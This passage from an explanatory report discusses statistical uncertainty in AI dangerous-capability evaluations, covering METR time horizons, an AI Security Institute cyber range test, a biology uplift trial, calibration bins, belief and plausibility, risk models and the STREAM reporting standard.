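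METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that its capabilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, so none of the intervals above measures the uncertainty in that judgement.

### Other tasks with the same human time

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and its human testers start without the background knowledge an employee would have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead covers research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks requiring two to four hours of human work rose from 23% to 46%. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year, gives about 70% for a three-hour task. The models, tasks and scoring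 all differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies' models, but they show that a probability of success on "a three-hour task" has little meaning without a description of the tasks. Within OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 25% of those involving writing code for inference and serving.

METR has tried to discourage broader readings. In a January post on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

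METR updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that no program can score. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. As with the graded answers, this outcome is an expert judgment, and other experts might have been more generous. A count of zero also doesn't establish that the true rate is zero, as with the bin that contained no useful answers.

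Longer tasks address the old suite's shortage of tasks at the top of its range. Open-ended tasks address a different weakness, since METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. But as evaluations include more work that is hard to score, their results depend more on who scores it.

Outsiders can't always examine the definition or the data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Recomputing an interval, as is done for the counts below, requires the underlying data.

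### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports results that need no fitted curve. One test asks a model to take over a simulated corporate network, called a cyber range, through a 32-step attack. In the institute's 2026 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

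The exact binomial formula gives widely overlapping 95% intervals of 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of nine successes as given). The ten attempts provide only weak evidence that the later version is better at this test, although other tests may show it more clearly.

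The intervals assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is plausible if each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the network and the model carries nothing over from earlier attempts. A fault in the testing software that affected several attempts at once would break the assumption, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the intervals show. A change of settings halfway through the ten attempts would also break the assumption.

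Even if the assumption holds, the population consists only of further attempts by the same model on the same network, with the same tools and compute limits. For a claim about corporate networks in general, the institute's ten attempts are a sample of one, because they were all on one network. A thousand more attempts on that network would narrow the first interval to a few percentage points but would not show how the model performs on other networks.

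This distinction affects estimates of an attacker's chances. With a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 29% at the lower end of the interval and over 99% at the upper end. But attempts on a real network are unlikely to be independent. If a flaw is missing, every attempt that relies on it fails, and defenders who notice the first attempt can block the second. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

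The institute also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, which suggests much greater capability than 3 completions in 10 attempts. Both figures are correct, but their relevance depends on the attacker's goal. Stealing one file may not require all 32 steps, while taking control of the network does. With only ten attempts, sampling error is the main problem in estimating how often the model would take over this network completely. In estimating the risk to real companies, the absence of defenders from the test could easily matter more, and the counts can't be used to determine how much.

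### Nine successes in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either access to language models or ordinary internet resources only. Together the tasks represent a virology workflow, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed it. The completion rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without them.

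These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one success. The exact 95% intervals are about 1% to 13% and 2% to 15%. A standard approximate interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8. The result is compatible with language models nearly tripling the completion rate or cutting it by more than three quarters, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no uplift.

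Nine successes are too few to settle the question, so after the trial Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines results from the separate tasks. This uses much more of the data, since far more people completed an individual task than the whole workflow. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. The statistical model estimates that access to language models multiplies success on a "typical" task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and its prior assumptions are right.

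The two results point in opposite directions because one measures completion of a whole workflow and the other measures success on a typical part of it. It isn't valid to multiply the 6.6% by 1.4 and estimate a 9.2% completion rate with language models. Someone who gets better at the easier tasks may still fail at the hardest one, which leaves the completion rate unchanged.

If the logarithm of the estimated uplift is roughly normally distributed, the published interval implies a probability of about 85% that language models help on a typical task. This probability depends on the statistical model's prior assumptions and on how it relates the tasks to one another. The trial can't show whether the probability is calibrated, because checking that would require many similar trials in which the true effect later became known.

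Here sampling error matters more than the definition of success. Changing the outcome moves the estimate from below 1 to above 1, but both intervals include 1 as well as effects large enough to worry about. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair however Hong and colleagues recruited the participants, but it doesn't make the participants representative of people who would misuse biology, who may have more training, time or motivation. The language models date from mid-2025, so neither the 5.2% nor the 1.4 is an estimate for models released in 2026.

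## How to report dangerous-capability estimates without the guarantee

An evaluator with 1,000 labelled answers can report a lot without claiming a calibration guarantee for continuous probabilities. The reporting options differ in their assumptions, the number of labels they need and how much a reader learns about a single answer.

### Counts and bins

Reporting a count requires the fewest assumptions. The panel judged 200 of the 1,000 answers useful, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 17.6% to 22.6%. This interval supports a claim about further answers from the same population if the evaluator drew the 1,000 independently and defined "useful" before the panel began reading. But it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be useful.

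Counts for subgroups are equally sound if the evaluator chooses the subgroups before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise, the subgroup with the highest observed rate may stand out only by chance. For example, if twenty topics each had fifty answers and a true rate of 20%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 31%.

A count of zero needs an interval too. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose minimum safety thresholds that all developers would share. They recommend exact intervals for the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, and give roughly 0.03 to 0.56 for a model that completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Yet they list the success rate of three other models as below 0.05 because none of them completed the attack in 10 or 15 attempts. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.26 after 10 straight failures and 0.18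 after 15, and it doesn't fall below 0.05 until there have been 59.

Binned probabilities give more detail about individual answers. With five groups of 200, the evaluator can report rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, along with the exact ranges calculated earlier, which all hold at once with 90% confidence. The evaluator can then say, for example, that new answers in the fourth group are useful between 18% and 33% of the time. This method requires a few hundred labels per group and group edges that don't depend on the verdicts. Its main drawback is that two answers with almost the same score can get 25% and 60% if they fall on either side of an edge.

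### A curve with its assumptions attached

A fitted curve has no such jumps and can work with fewer labels, but the accuracy of its probabilities depends on its assumed shape. The report should therefore call these probabilities model-based, name the method and the assumption, and give the results of reasonable alternatives. For answer 1,001, Platt scaling might give 30%, isotonic regression 27% and the bin 25%. If the two alternatives had instead given 12% and 45%, the report should include those results too.

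The spread from 25% to 30% is not a confidence interval, because all three methods use the same 1,000 labels and an unlucky sample pushes them in the same direction. The evaluator can estimate this sampling error separately by resampling the labelled answers and refitting the curve, as METR does for its time horizons, but this doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape.

Bins provide a partial check on the curve's shape. If the curve averaged 40% in the fourth bin, that average would be outside the exact range of 18% to 33%, and the evaluator should reject the curve or at least say where it fails. A curve that passes in all five bins could still be wrong within them.

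### A decision at a stated cutoff

Sometimes the reader only needs to know what will happen to an answer. Suppose the evaluator decided in advance to send every answer above a certain score to expert review, and the cutoff falls between the third and fourth groups. Reviewers would read 400 of the 1,000 answers, including 170 of the 200 useful ones. The other 30 useful answers would go unreviewed, a miss rate of 15%, with an exact 95% interval of about 10% to 21%.

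These figures don't require converting scores into probabilities. The evaluator must have chosen the cutoff before seeing the labels, or on separate labels, because a cutoff picked for its low miss rate on these 1,000 answers will probably do worse on the next 1,000. A reader who considers missed answers more serious would want a different cutoff, and can't work out its error rates from the figures for this one. Certifying a low cutoff calibration error would show that no other cutoff does much better under the same weighting of errors, but 1,000 labels are far too few for that.

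### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking additional questions when ignorance matters more than chance. The paper, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, is about experts' judgements of AI catastrophes, not test scores. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.

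Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so the Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against rolling a star, is 4/6. The natural probability estimate is 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star, which assumes the hidden sides are similar to the visible ones. If each hidden side were instead equally likely to be a star or a blank, the probability would be 5/12.

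Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). A stated probability of 25% could mean a [C, N, I] of [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The Plausibility is 25% for the first triplet and 99.7% for the second.

The same arithmetic can account for gaps in a test. Suppose an evaluator judges that the 1,000 answers represent 70% of the requests the model will receive, and knows nothing about the other 30%. Ignoring sampling error, at least 0.7 × 20% = 14% of all answers will be useful and at most 14% + 30% = 44%. Reporting 20% would assume that untested requests get useful answers at the same rate as tested ones. The range avoids that assumption but still relies on the evaluator's judgement of 70%.

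Ranges of this kind get harder to interpret when an analyst combines estimates from several experts. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and shows how much the combined estimate depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are two ways to combine independent judgements that conflict.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
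|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% reliable, otherwise ignorance | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 30% reliable, otherwise ignorance | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the combined 4% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats each figure as separate evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had read the same papers, an analyst should instead use a compromise between their figures, which is about 17% by the usual method.

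Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability. People may also be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities, because they have had less practice. Lohn recommends still asking for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

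### Claims about a whole model

None of the figures for the 1,000 answers is the probability that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Without giving any probability, a developer can report a rule, the test result and the action that follows. Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for cyberattacks that would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once the lower end of the exact interval for the model's completion rate on the simulated network is above zero. The number of attempts, the computing budget and the test software would be fixed in advance.

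They use the lower bound so that the result doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". But the lower end of an exact interval is above zero after any success, even one in a thousand attempts, so the rule is equivalent to "at least one completion". That may be sensible, because one genuine completion proves that the model can complete the attack. Chance matters more when there are no successes. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row and so not meeting the rule.

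A developer who wants protection against chance in both directions has to specify a threshold success rate. If the rule required the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had two and would not trigger this rule, but Claude Mythos Preview had six in the later evaluation and would. Both models trigger the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose. They describe Mythos Preview as substantially ahead on this test, but if the two models had the same success rate, a gap at least as large as six to two would occur about 17% of the time.

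### How risk models use test results

To estimate real-world harm from test results, an evaluator needs a risk model, which multiplies estimates for each step between a capability and its consequences. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and find no consensus on the best methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

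Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm from each type of attack as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, add up the differences over all types of attack, and multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The result for a model at the level of Mythos Preview, available to any paying customer, is $67.9 billion a year in additional harm.

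Little of this figure comes from tests. The simulated network attack informs P for one class of attacker. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own estimates, scaled to a published figure of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage. Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other mass-market attacks, which don't resemble the simulated one. Anterola and colleagues say the inputs are illustrative, and their main conclusion depends only on whether the harm exceeds $1 billion. Using the published range for cybercrime damage, $100 billion to $1 trillion, would put their result between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The harm exceeds $1 billion throughout that range, but may not under every change in the other inputs.

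Their dollar figures are single values. The method they adapt, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), produces a range of results instead. Experts give a most likely value and an interval for each input, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations of inputs. The spread of the results supports statements such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". That percentage describes the experts' uncertainty. More draws make the calculation more precise but add no evidence about attacks.

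The percentage also depends on whether the experts' errors are correlated. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the chance of passing each is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. If the five uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If they are fully correlated, because a capable attacker is better at every stage, the five chances are all 40% or all 60%, and the average is 4.4%. The probability that all five are 60%, which would give the attack a 7.8% chance of success, rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2.

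Anterola and colleagues don't propose a working threshold for biological weapons. Developers and experts can compare cyber estimates with records of breaches and losses. But there have been practically no successful modern attacks with sophisticated biological weapons, so nobody can check estimates of N, P or h for them against outcomes. Experts can refine these estimates by discussing them, but the estimates remain judgements about events that have not happened.

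### Checking an expert's probabilities

An expert who estimates a 10% chance of a major AI-assisted attack next year can't attach a distribution-free guarantee to that estimate. The guarantees for binning depend on labelled cases drawn from the same population as the new case. The expert relies on analogies, theory and experience, and the event may have no earlier cases.

We can still check the expert's record once enough forecasts have resolved. People tend to state round numbers, so the same probability recurs, and we can count how often the events given that probability happened. If an expert gave each of 100 events a 10% chance and 18 happened, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 11% to 27%, so the expert's 10% is probably too low. This assumes that the events are independent, which 100 events in the same war or election would not be. The Brier score doesn't need repeated values,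 but it can only compare experts who answered the same questions, because some questions are harder than others.

Checking probabilities for rare events takes many more forecasts. If an expert gave each of 300 events a 1% chance and three happened, the exact interval for the true rate is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the rate could still be almost three times what the expert stated. A good record on ordinary questions also may not carry over to catastrophes. A closer test is to have the same experts forecast results that will soon be known, such as how many of the next 1,000 answers the panel will find useful or how often the next model will complete the simulated network attack.

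Experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method of Murray and colleagues, used a structured elicitation with human experts for one scenario and language models for estimates on a larger scale. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also proposes replacing human experts with language models, partly because outsiders can't reproduce a person's subjective probability. Reproducibility helps an auditor trace a number's source. But a language model can give the same wrong number every time, so its forecasts need a record of resolved cases, just as an expert's do.

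### What the STREAM standard covers

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results in the documents that developers publish with new models. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Several concern the problems discussed here:

- the score ranges that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent, and whether the evaluator set them before the test
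- the agreement between an automated grader and human experts
- a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty, with the number of test runs
- the results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluator registered them beforehand
- predictions of how performance might improve over the next three to six months

The last of these would, over time, produce the kind of resolved forecasts that outsiders could score.

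None of the criteria covers converting scores into probabilities. A developer could meet all of them and still present a grader's 0.3 as a 30% chance, without saying how many labels support it. The criterion on graders would not expose the problem, because McCaslin and colleagues accept a rank correlation as a measure of agreement. The grader in Jin and colleagues' study, for example, ranked dialogues much as the experts did but gave them far higher marks.

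The criterion on uncertainty leaves a smaller gap. The evaluator chooses how to measure uncertainty, and an interval calculated from ten runs of the same questions shows how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how much the score would change with different questions.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess how fully developers report their tests, and they state that a report can comply even if the tests are badly flawed. Certifying probabilities is outside that purpose, but STREAM could be extended with a short requirement for any developer who publishes a probability. The developer would state the outcome it refers to, the number and source of the labelled items, the conversion method, the margin with its failure probability, and the population the figure applies to.

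### Two ways to report the same 1,000 answers

The following invented paragraph overclaims:

> Our calibrated grader gives answer 1,001 a 29.7% probability of helping an attacker. Its expected calibration error is 0.03, so its probabilities are accurate to within three percentage points. Overall, there is a 20% chance that the model provides dangerous help, which is below our 25% threshold for stronger safeguards.

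The same data support this version:

> We drew 1,000 questions at random from our test population and collected one answer to each. Three experts judged every answer without seeing the grader's scores, and a majority found 200 of them materially useful (20%, exact 95% interval 17.6% to 22.6%). We ranked the answers by score and divided them into five equal groups. The shares judged useful, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, were 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. With 90% confidence, the true rates all lie within 0–2%, 2–10%, 6–16%, 18–33% and 52–68%, respectively. The score of a new answer, number 1,001, falls in the fourth group, so we give it a 25% probability of being useful. Platt scaling gives 30%, but it assumes a logistic relation that we cannot verify. These figures apply to new answers from the same test population. We have not measured how often attackers would get useful answers,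 and we give no probability that the model has crossed our capability threshold.

The 29.7% comes from a fitted curve, and its decimal place suggests a precision that 1,000 labels can't provide. The second version leads with the bin's 25%, which has a range that holds for any distribution, and presents the curve's figure as an alternative with its assumption. (Strictly, the evaluator should leave the answers at the group edges out of the rates, which hardly changes them.)

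An expected calibration error of 0.03 is an average, so individual probabilities can be off by much more than three percentage points. The usual binned estimate of this error can also be too low.

"Helping an attacker" turns the experts' verdict about a text into a claim about an event that nobody observed.

The last sentence of the overclaiming paragraph wrongly equates the share of useful answers with the chance that the model helps someone, because a person can ask more than once. If the developer's threshold is a 25% share of useful answers on this test, the comparison is legitimate, though the upper end of the interval, 22.6%, is better support for it than the 20%. The developer should then state that this is the threshold and show that it was set before the test.

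### When a decision-maker wants one number

A minister or chief executive may find the longer paragraph useless, because somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and five ranges with a list of reservations don't settle that. Murray and colleagues make a good case for numbers. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and regulators could not enforce a limit of "rarely". Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, because a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to refute than a forecast that it will rise "significantly".

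Readers could also fairly object that the impossibility proofs rely on strange distributions such as the striped world, while some continuous methods without a guarantee did well in experiments.

Neither objection justifies hiding where a number came from. A Platt-scaled 30% may well be the best available estimate, even though the labels alone can't guarantee it. If a report says "30%, assuming a logistic relation, from 1,000 answers to our own test questions", a decision-maker has a single number to use and an auditor can see what to check. For dangerous capabilities, the reference to the test questions is probably the more important qualification. Attackers' requests are likely to differ from those questions, which could distort the estimate far more than a non-logistic relation between scores and outcomes.

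Often the decision doesn't require a precise number either. Suppose reviewing an answer is worthwhile if it has at least a 10% chance of being useful. The fourth group's whole range, 18% to 33%, is above that, so its answers are worth reviewing whether the best estimate is 25% or 30%. Only the third group, at 6% to 16%, is in doubt. With a loss of 0.1 for a needless review and 0.9 for a missed useful answer, the expected loss per answer from reviewing this group is 0.04 higher than from skipping it if the true rate is 6%, and 0.06 lower if the true rate is 16%. A developer who wants to limit the worst mistake should therefore review the third group too, and can defend that choice without claiming to know the rate.
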